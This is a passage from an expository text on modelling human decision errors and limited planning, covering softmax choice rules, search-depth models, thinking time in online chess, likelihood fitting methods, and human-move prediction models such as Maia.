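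Van Opheusden and his colleagues ran seven laboratory experiments. In the first, 40 people played each other without a time limit, and the model, fitted separately to each person, predicted 41 per cent of the moves that the researchers had held back. On an empty board, a random guess would be right one time in 36. Another 40 people played against computer opponents and then chose between two moves in positions that the researchers had picked to be difficult. The model, fitted only to their games, predicted 59 per cent of these choices, where guessing would get 50. The model outperformed a predictor that always picked a correct move. Some of that advantage may arise because several moves often lead to the same result under perfect play, and the predictor had to pick among them at random.

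The researchers also compared the model with 22 alternatives, many of which lacked one of its components. They concluded that the pattern-based score, the tree search and the overlooked patterns were all essential for predicting people's choices. Response times and eye movements also support the search component. People tended to take longer in positions where the model built a larger tree, though the correlation was only moderate (0.35 on average). The researchers also recorded the eye movements of ten people, and the squares these people looked at correlated with the squares the model searched (0.54 on average). When 30 observers tried to tell the model's games from human ones, they were right only 55 per cent of the time.

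The researchers then used the model to study what improves with practice. They had 30 people play over five sessions and measured *planning depth*, the length of the best line in the model's tree. Between the first session and the last, depth rose by about one move and players overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system in chess, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 per cent. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights that players gave to the patterns became slightly less accurate. A phone version of the game gave similar results in a less artificial setting. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users who had played at least 100 games, depth rose by nearly one move and overlooked patterns became rarer. Unlike the laboratory players' weights, the users'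 weights improved, perhaps because they started out worse.

An older theory holds that experts win by recognising patterns, and the researchers suggest that this skill leads to deeper planning. In a memory test, people who had completed the five sessions reconstructed the game's important patterns better than newcomers did. A player who sees those patterns faster can evaluate more positions per second and so search further.

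In the time-pressure experiment, thirty people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth rose with the time available, as it should if the measure reflects how much people calculate, but their results did not improve. According to the fitted model, players with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of searching further. It is not obvious why extra time would make people less attentive, and some of the errors the model attributes to inattention may have another cause.

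The estimated planning depths are uncertain. In the best fits, people look four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. Because the model stops searching at random, it often continues after its choice has settled. A version that stops when its choice is unlikely to change gives lower depths, but the researchers cannot determine the stopping threshold from choices alone. They therefore cannot identify planning depth from people's moves, although they found that it increased with practice at every threshold they tried.

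### Thinking for as long as it pays

Random stopping is a simplification, since people presumably think longer when there is more to gain. *Resource-rational analysis* builds on that idea by assuming that people make the best use of their limited time and mental effort. It grew out of work in artificial intelligence by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 treated each step of a calculation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. A step helps only if it may change the final choice for the better, and it takes time the player could have used for something else. The player should stop when the expected gain from the next step is less than the value of that time.

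The theory doesn't require people to do this calculation in their heads, since a good rule of thumb could produce nearly the same behaviour. But Howard, drawing on the economist Barton Lipman, asks why people who cannot find the best action should be able to find the best way of looking for it, which is arguably a harder problem. Online chess provides a lot of evidence on whether people come close to the best way of looking, because the site Lichess records how long players take over every move.

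Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million games from this site. To measure how much a player stood to gain by thinking, they used Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than people. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish selects after looking one step ahead with the move it selects after looking fifteen steps ahead. The *benefit of computation* is how much the second move improves the chance of winning over the first, as estimated by the deeper search. In one of their examples, the shallow search recommends capturing a pawn with the queen, which allows the opponent to sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. The deeper search finds an exchange of queens that prevents this, so the benefit is large. When both searches recommend the same move, the benefit is zero.

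In all eleven time settings, players spent longer on moves where thinking had a larger benefit. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move where thinking could add 40 percentage points to the chance of winning than on a move where it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was modestly stronger for better players. But within a player's game, the correlation between benefit and thinking time was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time has other causes.

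This measure depends on what a calculation reveals, which a player cannot know before doing it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit. They assumed that a player starts with a rough value for each of five candidate moves and some idea of how wrong each value might be. The expected benefit of thinking is high when the values are close together and unreliable. This second measure predicted thinking time better than the first. It predicted longer thought even in positions where the obvious move turned out to be the best and thinking had gained nothing. Players still need a sense of which first impressions to distrust, and the researchers supplied this from Stockfish's deep search without explaining how a person would acquire it.

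Russek and his colleagues also estimated how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players with different amounts of time left won from similar positions. Each further second lowers the chance by more than the last, and the effect is larger when little time is left. A player who responded ideally to this would think longer as the benefit of thinking grows, but less than proportionately. Real players do the same, but they adjusted less than the ideal player to the time left. They also moved at different speeds in different time settings, even with the same time left and the same benefit from thinking, which suggests that they learn a typical pace for each type of game.

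This comparison covers the pattern of thinking times but gives little evidence about whether people think for the right amount of time overall. Howard tested that directly, using about 25 million Lichess moves from games with limits between 15 seconds and 15 minutes per player. If players divide their time optimally, one more second on the current move should raise their chance of winning by as much as losing that second later would lower it. If the extra second adds half a percentage point now but losing it later takes away a whole point, the player should have moved sooner.

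Researchers can use the results of games with different amounts of time left to estimate how much using up a second hurts a player's result. The benefit of thinking for that second is harder to estimate, because players spend longer on difficult moves, so a simple comparison would make thinking look harmful. Howard compared moves by the same player, at the same turn and in positions with similar evaluations, in games with different time limits. A longer limit makes people think longer regardless of how difficult the move is. Because the first seconds of thought help more than later ones, comparing a game with a faster one gives an upper bound on the benefit of the last second of thought in the slower game.

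In the 30-second and one-minute games, even this upper bound on the gain from a second of thought was only about half the loss from using that second. Five-minute games showed a similar gap, but it is not statistically reliable after allowing for the number of tests. By a rough calculation, players in these games took about 40 per cent too long over their moves. The excess was concentrated among weaker players and in the later stages of games, when time was short. For the lowest-rated players in the fastest games, the loss from using a second was three to six times the gain. For the best players, Howard found no significant departure from the optimum at any time limit, although the test could miss a small one.

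Lichess's low-time warning provides some supporting evidence. In one-minute games, the site beeps and turns the clock red when a player has ten seconds left. The clock is visible throughout, so a player who was already using time optimally should not need the warning. After the beep, players moved faster and made bigger mistakes. Since they had previously been thinking for too long, the change probably helped them on balance, but Howard could not rule out that it made some of them too hasty. Weaker players reacted more strongly.

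The two studies' findings are compatible. Russek and colleagues showed that people think longer in positions where thinking helps, while Howard showed that they do not speed up enough when time runs short. In both studies, players adjusted only weakly to the clock, and stronger players came closer to the ideal. People therefore vary their thinking time, but most do not use it optimally under time pressure. A model that assumes an ideal division of time would be reasonable for strong players with time to spare, but it would misrepresent weak players in fast games, who lose partly because they think too long and then have to rush. Both studies use Stockfish to evaluate positions, however, and its evaluations may understate how difficult some positions are for people.

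### Inferring the budget from the moves

Move times are not always available, and an observer may have only the actions to go on. Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of calculation as a hidden quantity and infer it from what people do. In their *latent inference budget model*, a person draws a budget b for each decision and runs a search that stops when the budget runs out. The probability of an action is then

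P(a in s) = sum over budgets b of P(b) × P(a in s, given the reward and budget b).

Suppose that half of a player's budgets are small and half are large, and that the player finds a good move 10 per cent of the time with a small budget and 90 per cent of the time with a large one. If the player finds the move, the chance that the budget was large rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Over many decisions, an observer can estimate how the player's budgets are distributed. If the reward is also unknown, the observer can look for the combination of reward and budgets that makes the observed actions most probable.

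Trying every possible budget would normally be slow. The researchers avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which improve their answer step by step and can return their current answer at any step. A single run with the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones, so it supplies every term in the sum.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated walkers in mazes with five exits. The walkers looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method recovered these numbers almost perfectly. It predicted 44 per cent of their actions, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model. The softmax model also could not distinguish the walkers by how far they looked ahead, because its fitted precision was about the same for all five. But the researchers generated the walkers' behaviour with the same model they then fitted, so the test shows that the method can work and offers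 no evidence about people.

The human evidence is more mixed. In a dataset of 948 games, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. Here the budget is the number of times the speaker considers how the listener will understand a word, similar to the levels in level-k models. A speaker who does this may call a purple patch "blue" if one of the other patches is a more obvious purple. The model classed speakers in the least successful pairs as purely literal and those in the more successful pairs as a mixture. But its predictions were hardly better than a softmax version's (84.0 against 83.9 per cent), and slightly worse when the researchers grouped the games by difficulty.

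In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as one would expect if they measure thinking. The gain in prediction was again small. The model with inferred budgets predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for a search model that varied how strongly each group relied on its first impressions, 43.6 per cent for a search with the same budget for everyone, and 42.1 per cent for an imitation model with no search. The chess test did not include a plain softmax model. It also assumed that players want to win, so it did not test whether the method can recover what people value.

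Later work has linked the planning budget to thinking time. Allie, a chess program that Jacob and others described in 2024, predicts how long a person would think in a position and searches for longer where people would think for longer. Its search times therefore roughly follow the pattern that Russek and his colleagues measured, without the assumption that human thinking times are ideal.

### Which positions produce errors

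Two chess positions might each have a best move worth 1.0 and only one alternative, worth 0.8. In the first, the best move wins a queen at once. In the second, it gives up a rook and wins only four moves later. A softmax player with β = 5 chooses the worse move 27 per cent of the time in both positions, because the values are the same. A player who looks two moves ahead will almost always find the best move in the first position and usually miss it in the second.

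All of the models with limited thinking predict that errors will cluster in certain positions, but they differ on which ones. If players rely on a habitual default, errors occur where the usual move is bad. If they search only a little, errors occur where a shallow search and a deep one disagree, and if they divide their time badly, errors occur late in fast games. These models are still quite random. The four-in-a-row model randomly ignores a different set of patterns on every move, so the same person may see a win the first time they reach a position and miss it the next. It therefore doesn't predict that a player will repeat the same mistake every time, as Boris does.

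A modeller could get a similar effect from the softmax rule by giving each position its own β. But to set β for a position that nobody has played yet, the modeller would need a measure of how hard the position is, and that measure requires a theory of how people think.

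## How are these models fitted when the pay-offs are known?

Researchers have to estimate each model's parameters, such as the precision β or the chance that a search stops, from people's choices. This is easiest when the reward is already known, as in a laboratory game with money prizes or a chess game that both players want to win. Researchers can then compute the value of every action, and the only unknown is how the person falls short of optimal play.

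The usual method is to find the numbers that give the observed choices the highest probability. This probability is called the *likelihood*. If errors are independent, it is the product of the probabilities of the single choices:

L(β) = P(a₁ in s₁) × P(a₂ in s₂) × … × P(aₙ in sₙ),

where aᵢ is the action that the person took in situation sᵢ. Researchers normally work with its logarithm, because a product of hundreds of probabilities is a vanishingly small number and the logarithm turns it into a sum.

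Suppose White has met 100 positions with two sensible moves, one worth 0.2 more than the other, and has taken the better move 73 times. With two options, the softmax rule becomes

P(better move) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap in value)).

The likelihood, P⁷³ × (1 − P)²⁷, is highest when P equals the observed share, 0.73. Then 0.2β = log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, so β is about 5. The table compares this estimate with some others.

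| β | Chance of the better move | Likelihood compared with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 59,000 times lower |
| 2.5 | 62% | 13 times lower |
| 5 | 73% | the same |
| 10 | 88% | about 4,300 times lower |

With a hundred choices, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.1, so any β between roughly 3 and 7 is plausible.

### Testing the rule

Testing the softmax rule requires a second gap, because at a single gap some β fits any share between 50 and 100 per cent. At β = 5, White should take the better of two moves 98 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.8. If White does so only 88 per cent of the time, a β of about 2.5 fits that share. The best single fit to both gaps is a β of 2.8, which predicts 64 per cent at the small gap and 90 per cent at the large one. With 100 choices at each gap, chance would produce a mismatch this large about 3 times in 100. With 1,000 at each,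 chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the softmax rule with a fixed β does not describe how this player's choices change with the gap.

The modeller could add a lapse rate, which is a fixed chance of moving at random. A β of about 7 with a lapse rate of 23 per cent reproduces both shares exactly. But this model has two free parameters fitted to two percentages, so testing it requires data from a third gap.

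The other common fix is to let β depend on the situation. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes replacing β with a function of the situation's features, but tests this only on simulated agents in a small grid world. But if every situation has its own β, the rule can fit any set of two-option choices in which people take the better option more than half the time, so the modeller needs a separate measure of difficulty.

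In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) suggest measuring how easy two options are to compare by the difference in their value relative to how dissimilar they are. A phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 a gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, because the second plan's only advantage is five cents a month. If the first plan instead charged $32 and $1.60, the customer would have to weigh a much higher monthly fee against a much lower price per gigabyte. In softmax terms, β is lower for this second comparison. When people faced the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose differently the second time in the problems with the hardest trade-offs than in those with the easiest. Some of these problems used goods whose values the experimenters had set, so differences in taste should matter less there.

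In a preprint on matrix games, Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to set the precision from the pay-offs, then looked for features of the games associated with low precision. In the strongest associations, players were noisier when their own top prize exceeded the other player's, when their pay-offs varied more and when the solution took more steps of reasoning. They were more precise when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible prize. Together the features explained about a third of the variation in precision. In 500 new games, an index built from these features again identified the games where choices responded less to differences in expected pay-off. People also took longer and felt less sure of their choices in those games, but both correlations were weak (about 0.24).

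### Fitting by simulation

Some models have no formula for the probability of a choice. The four-in-a-row model, for example, overlooks different patterns and adds fresh noise on every move, so researchers have to estimate the probability by simulation. They can run the model 100 times in the same position and count how often it plays the person's move. But if the model plays that move one time in 200, there is about a 61 per cent chance that it won't appear in any of the 100 runs. The estimated probability is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so one move is enough to rule out the whole model.

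A small correction to the count avoids an infinite value but leaves the estimate biased. As van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) explain in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, no fixed number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the logarithm, and the bias is worst for the moves least likely under the model. They propose *inverse binomial sampling* instead.

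1. Run the model in the person's position until it plays the person's move, and call the number of runs K.
2. If K is 1, record zero. Otherwise, record −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)) as the estimated logarithm of the move's probability.
3. Do the same for every move and add up the results.

A match on the fourth run gives −1.83, the logarithm of 0.16. To see why the estimates are right on average, let p be the true probability. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k runs all miss, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The sum therefore averages (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …, which is the standard series for −log p.

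The method takes 1/p runs on average, so it uses most of its runs on surprising moves, where a fixed number of runs performs worst. A single estimate has a standard deviation of up to 1.28, so the total over 400 moves could be off by about 26. Researchers often regard a difference of 5 to 10 between two models as strong evidence. Averaging 100 repetitions would reduce the error to 2.6. Averaging would not remove a bias, because every repetition would contain it. On three test problems, the method generally recovered parameters more accurately than fixed sampling with the same average number of runs.

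The model must give the person's move some chance of occurring, or the runs would never end. A lapse rate guarantees this. With 1 per cent lapses on an empty board of 36 squares, every move has a probability of at least 1 in 3,600.

### Checking a fit

Adding free parameters to a model nearly always improves its fit to the data in hand, so researchers hold back some choices and test the model on those. For the four-in-a-row model, van Opheusden and colleagues split each player's moves into five parts, fitted the model to four and predicted the fifth. Holding back random choices like this tests whether the model can predict more behaviour in familiar situations. Wright and Leyton-Brown instead held back whole games to test whether the model carries over to new ones, which is harder.

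A second check, *parameter recovery*, tests whether the data could reveal the parameters if the model were true. The researcher simulates players with known parameters, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the true values. Suppose a simulated player has β = 5 and every pair of moves differs by 2 points, the gap between a win and a loss. This player errs about once in 22,000 choices, so a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain no errors, and a β of 50 would fit it just as well. Using moves closer in value would solve the problem. The four-in-a-row model passed this check even for planning depth, although its depth estimates depend on the assumed stopping rule. Parameter recovery assumes the model is true, so it cannot detect that the model is wrong.

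Simulating from a fitted model can reveal that it fails to reproduce the behavior it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give an example with two artificial learners, one that distinguishes between situations and one that does not. They fitted a model of the first kind to both. When they ran the fitted models, the simulated learning curves matched the first learner's but not the second's.

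None of these checks tells the researcher how much better a model could do. Getting half of all choices right may be poor in a game where everybody chooses the same action and excellent in one where people are evenly divided. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model with both a naive rule and the best possible predictor:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

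Researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that predicts, for each game, the action most people chose in the training data. In one set of 16,660 choices from 359 three-action games, random guessing was wrong 66 per cent of the time, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model 49 per cent and the lookup table 41 per cent. The model closed 17 of the 25 percentage points between random guessing and the lookup table, so it was 68 per cent complete. In games where the level-1 action was much better than the others against a random opponent, completeness was 97 per cent. Completeness therefore depends on the set of games as well as the model. It may also reveal little about the model's parameters, because the model predicted the level-1 action in every game across a range of values for τ, the average number of reasoning steps, and so scored the same.

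A lookup table needs many choices per game and cannot predict play in a new game, so researchers usually use a flexible machine-learning predictor as the benchmark instead. That predictor may fall short of the best possible, especially with limited data, which makes the theories look more complete than they are. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that some economic models come close to this benchmark and others fall far below it. On Zhu and colleagues' games, with a neural network as the benchmark, Nash equilibrium was 22 per cent complete. A softmax model with one step of reasoning, an allowance for risk aversion and the same precision in every game reached 82 per cent. Letting precision vary by game raised this to 91 per cent, closing half the remaining gap. The gain was smaller for plain quantal response equilibrium, which rose from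 76.5 to 80 per cent in the preprint.

A model might also score well because it can fit almost anything, as Haile and colleagues found with unrestricted quantal response. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, *restrictiveness*, which tests how closely a model can fit made-up data. A good model fits real choices well and made-up ones badly.

### When the data come from many people

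Even a completeness of 100 per cent would not show that the remaining errors are noise. Suppose 100 people each face the same chess position once, and 73 choose the better of two moves that differ by 0.2. They might all have β = 5, or 73 of them might always play the better move in that position and the other 27 always play the worse one. The softmax rule with β = 5 predicts the pooled share perfectly in both cases, and its completeness would be 100 per cent because the benchmark uses the pay-offs but not the identity of the player. In the second case, a predictor that also used each person's habit would make no errors.

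Pooling choices from people with different β can also make the softmax rule appear to fail when everyone follows it. The 73 and 88 per cent in the earlier example could come from a group in which half the people have a β of about 1.4 and the other half about 10.4, with every member following the rule perfectly. The lapse model produces the same shares. At a gap of 0.4, the mixed group would choose the better move 81 per cent of the time and the lapse model 84 per cent, so it would take more than a thousand pooled choices to tell them apart reliably. Sorting the choices by person would show the difference with far fewer choices.

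Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows that such mixtures can also be mistaken for difficulty in comparing options. Her example comes from an experiment on snacks, where the values were unknown but the problem is the same. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent. Under the softmax rule with one set of values, the first two shares imply 88 per cent for the third. The gap could mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but the shares also fit a population in which everyone chooses consistently, 58 per cent rank KitKat first and fruit last, and most of the others prefer fruit to any chocolate. In this experiment and another on judging images, differences between people explained the data better than differences in difficulty.

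Her result bears on the evidence that β varies by situation. Zhu and colleagues fitted the share of people choosing each action, so if choices in a game respond weakly to pay-offs, individuals could be choosing noisily or could consistently disagree with one another. Their subjects' longer thinking times and lower confidence are weak evidence of noise. Shubatt and Yang's finding is harder to explain by disagreement between people, because it concerns people who contradicted themselves.

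Fitting each person separately avoids the mixture but often leaves too few choices per person. Someone who takes the better move ten times out of ten gets an infinite β. As a compromise, *hierarchical models* give each person their own β but assume that these values come from a common distribution, whose average and spread the researcher estimates from everyone's choices together. Suppose β averages 5 in the population with a standard deviation of 2, and the estimate from one person's choices alone is 9 with a standard error of 3. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the combined estimate is about 6.2. With sixteen times as many choices, the standard error would fall to 0.75 and the combined estimate would rise to 8.5. The assumed distribution therefore matters most for people with few choices. A single bell curve would poorly describe the group above, in which nobody has a β near the average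 of 5.9.

A hierarchical softmax model still treats each person's errors as independent. If the 27 people who chose the worse move all did so from habit, a researcher with only one choice per person cannot detect this with any model. The researcher has to put the same people in the same position again. If everyone has β = 5, about 61 per cent of the whole group will repeat their first choice, compared with all of them if everyone is following a habit.

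## Are human errors random or do they repeat?

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom put the same people in the same position twice, but they can run a broader test on any task with a known goal. They compute the true value of every action and check whether anything else helps predict what people do. Under the softmax rule, earlier choices should not help, the type of position should matter only through the values of its actions, and skill should change how often people make errors but not which action is most likely. If any of these predictions fails, part of what the rule treats as noise is systematic.

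### Drawing a whole policy

Under the ordinary softmax rule, a person makes a fresh random draw for every action. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume instead that a person draws a whole policy once and then keeps to it. The probability of drawing policy π is

P(π) proportional to base(π) × exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn, and base(π) says how common the policy would be if rewards made no difference. Laidlaw and Dragan chose a base that favours policies with nearly the same action every time in a given situation. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person may still draw a policy with a steady fault in it.

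One of Boris's positions, where the wrong move loses 0.2, can show how the model uses earlier actions. Suppose a player there has one of only three habits: always right, always wrong, or an even random choice. The two steady habits have base weights of 45 per cent each, and the random one has 10 per cent. At β = 5, the exponential term multiplies the weights of the three habits by 1, 0.37 and 0.61 respectively, which gives the first row of the table after rescaling. Each time the player moves, Bayes' rule multiplies each habit's weight by the probability of that move under that habit.

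| Moves seen so far | Always right | Always wrong | Random | Forecast of a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 24% | 9% | 29% |
| One wrong | 0% | 85% | 15% | 92% |
| Two wrong | 0% | 92% | 8% | 96% |

The softmax rule with the same β gives a wrong move a 27 per cent probability on every visit, regardless of earlier moves. If the player had first made a wrong move and then a right one, only the random habit would have fit both moves, and the new model would have given a wrong move a 50 per cent probability.

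A person's action in one situation can also change the prediction of what they will do in another. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who walks back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. A policy that turns right at one square and left at the next wastes steps, so it gets a low reward and has a low probability. The likely policies go consistently one way or the other, so after the person takes a few steps to the right, the model predicts that they will continue around that side.

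Real games have far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network that receives the current situation together with 1,000 random numbers, where each set of numbers stands for one policy. Training pushed the network toward policies that earn a lot and differ from one another. They then drew 50,000 policies, let each play one game, and trained a second network on those games to predict the next action from the earlier ones. The procedure needs the game's rules and scoring but no recordings of people.

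### Cooking soup in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a small shared kitchen. They used recordings, each about three minutes long, of people playing together in three kitchens. The task was to predict each player's next action from the game so far. They compared the model with an imitation model trained on other people's games in the same kitchens.

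Neither the softmax model nor a model of optimal play predicted better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The new model, which uses a distribution over policies, predicted almost as well as the imitation model, although it had no data on human play before the game began. The researchers also give an example from each kitchen in which a player faced the same situation several times in one game and took the same inferior action each time. The new model's predictions adapted to the player, while the softmax model's stayed wrong.

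The result is weaker evidence of repeated mistakes than it first appears, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. The recordings have about 1,200 time steps in three minutes, or nearly seven per second, and people probably cannot decide and press keys that fast. Any model that often predicts "stay" will therefore score well. Laidlaw and Dragan confirmed this with a version given no information about the reward. It did about as well as the imitation model on the full data, mostly by predicting "stay", but did badly once they removed those actions. The softmax model improved when they removed them, though it remained behind the other two.

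Standing still too often is a systematic departure from optimal play, but a simple one. A softmax model with a default policy, as in the models of thinking costs, could allow for it with one extra parameter. The comparison also put softmax at a disadvantage because Laidlaw and Dragan did not fit β to the human games. They set it to 10 for both models because lower values produced players who earned almost nothing. Softmax with β at zero is random guessing, so a fitted β could not have done worse than guessing on the data used to fit it.

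Some of the advantage remains after these corrections, but not all of it comes from personal habits. In the apple-picking task, Laidlaw and Dragan simulated walkers who chose a direction at random on every trip. The new model still predicted these walkers better than softmax did, because a softmax walker sometimes turns round halfway and the simulated ones never did. People pursue a plan for several steps, and a model that treats each step as a separate draw misses this. When Laidlaw and Dragan replaced the new model's base with one that allowed more random policies, prediction got worse in all three kitchens, which is better evidence for steady habits.

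The researchers assumed that players were trying to maximize the game's score. This is reasonable for Overcooked, but a player who was slow because he did not care about the score would look the same as one who was slow because he lacked skill. They expected a better model of errors to also help infer unknown rewards, but left that for later work. Later chess studies have tested prediction on far more decisions, again with a fairly clear goal.

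### Matching moves in chess

In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that imitate Lichess players. Each network learned to predict the moves of players in one rating band, without searching ahead. Maia's successors use one network for all ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest, Maia-3. The table gives the share of human moves that each model predicted exactly, on the same 884,049 positions from fast games. These positions exclude the first ten moves of each game and any reached after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds.

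| Model | Year | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 2024 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

A strong engine is much worse at predicting human moves. In the original Maia study, Stockfish's first choice matched about a third to two-fifths of amateur moves, with more matches for better players. The gap varies with the positions and the engine's settings. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) implies a gap of only about five percentage points.

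Any such gap is a problem for the softmax rule. If every player followed the rule, no forecaster could match more moves than one who always named the best move, so an imitation model with unlimited data would only tie with a perfect engine.

But a better match rate does not prove that people's errors are systematic, because many of the extra matches may involve no error. Suppose a position has two equally good moves, so that neither is a mistake, and 90 per cent of people play the more natural one. An engine that picks between them arbitrarily matches people half the time on average, while an imitation model that predicts the more natural move matches them 90 per cent of the time. Engines also assume strong replies when they evaluate moves, so a move Stockfish ranks second may be the better choice against an amateur.

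The moves that Maia-3 misses are just as hard to interpret. In the four-move chess position from the first section, even a perfect forecaster of a softmax player with β = 5 would be right only 69 per cent of the time. A forecaster who does not know who is moving can face a similar limit when each player always makes the same move but different players choose different moves, like the 73 and 27 in the previous section. A match rate of 57 per cent could come from either kind of player.

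### What predicts a blunder?

The ambiguity about equally good moves disappears in endgames with few pieces, because computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position. Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used this in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016). They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They then compared how well the players' ratings, the time left and the difficulty of the position predicted blunders. Difficulty was by far the best predictor. Even a simple measure of it, the proportion of legal moves that are blunders, predicted better than ratings and time together.

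This finding does not by itself count against the softmax rule, because a softmax player also blunders more often when more of the legal moves are blunders. Suppose a player has a won position and ten legal moves, and every blunder leads to a draw, which is worth 1 point less than a win. At β = 3, each winning move is about 20 times as likely as each blunder. The player then blunders 5 per cent of the time if five of the moves are blunders and 31 per cent of the time if nine are.

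They also found that stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in some positions, which is harder to reconcile with the softmax rule. Under that rule, a higher β always lowers the chance of a blunder in these positions, because it shifts probability from the losing moves to the winning ones. Presumably, the stronger players were following a principle that usually works but fails in these positions, so anyone who knows the same principle is likely to repeat the mistake.

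Maia-2's predictions also suggest that many blunders depend on the position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for the lowest-rated players and the engine's best move for the highest-rated ones. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Under the softmax rule, a blunder should never be the most likely move. In 93.6 per cent of the collected positions, the move predicted for the highest-rated players deals with at least one of 172 simple features, such as a threat to a particular piece, that the move predicted for the lowest-rated players fails to deal with.

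These are a model's predictions, not counts of the moves people played in those positions. The researchers also selected the positions for this pattern, so the total is weak evidence of how common it is. But a network trained only to predict human moves would be unlikely to favour a blunder unless weak players often made it in similar positions. Players here repeat the same kind of mistake, such as overlooking an attack on a piece, in positions that may never occur twice.

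### Does it help to know the player?

Researchers can predict a mistake that many players share without knowing anything about the individual player. To find personal habits like Boris's, they have to add information about the player and see how much the predictions improve.

The simplest information to add to a model is the history of the current game. Apart from a few rules about repetition and castling, the value of a chess move depends only on the present position, so under the softmax rule the earlier moves should not change which move is most likely. Monroe and colleagues trained a small version of Maia-3 with and without this history. The model matched 54.0 per cent of human moves without it and 55.4 per cent when given the seven preceding positions. Most of the gain came from weaker players. Adding 24 more positions made no further difference, which suggests that the useful information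 is recent, perhaps a plan under way or a threat the opponent has just made. If the gain came from lasting habits, the longer history should have increased it.

Longer records of the same person improve predictions somewhat further. Early attempts to adapt Maia to individuals needed about 5,000 games per player to improve on the general model. Tang and colleagues reduced this to about 20. They trained Maia-2 on players with long records, giving each a set of numbers that represents their style. For a new player, the method finds similar players among these, starts from a blend of their numbers and adjusts it to the new player's moves. This raised the match rate from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent. From the same number of games, the method could also identify the right player among 1,100 candidates 89 per cent of the time.

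A player can be recognisable without repeating mistakes. She may, for example, like closed positions or exchange queens early, and these preferences need not weaken her play. The study dropped only the first five moves by each side, so familiar openings may also have helped identify players.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found an even smaller gain in accuracy. Adapting Maia-2 to 16 twentieth-century chess champions raised the average match rate only from 45.0 to 45.5 per cent. They then compared the overall distributions of the players' moves and found distinct styles that the match rate barely reflected. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones, two samples from the same champion never differed by more than 0.069, while samples from two different champions always differed by at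 least 0.101.

But the new measure can overstate similarity. When Sogliuzzo and colleagues added search to their adapted model, its moves became more similar to the champions' by this measure, while its match rate fell to 26.3 per cent. They acknowledge that part of the apparent similarity may arise because search spreads out the model's choices and because chess moves are compressed onto a small grid.

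In the preprint *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested how much knowing a player's identity improves a model's predictions, using the probability the model gives to the move played, a more sensitive measure than counting exact matches. Knowing the player reduced the average prediction error by 1.4 per cent for players rated 1000 to 1250, but by only 0.3 per cent for those rated 2250 to 2500 and 0.4 per cent for those rated above 2500. Weaker players may have more room for personal habits, because they choose from a wider range of moves.

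On present evidence, most of what chess models can predict about errors comes from the position and the player's level, and personal habits add a little. This may understate personal habits, because a few dozen numbers can describe a player's general style but not a list of specific positions that the player always misplays, and such positions rarely recur after the opening. In Carlson's data, 10.8 per cent of the held-out decisions repeated a move that the same player had already made in the same position, mainly in openings. This figure doesn't count the times a player returned to a position and chose a different move, so it doesn't measure how consistent players are.

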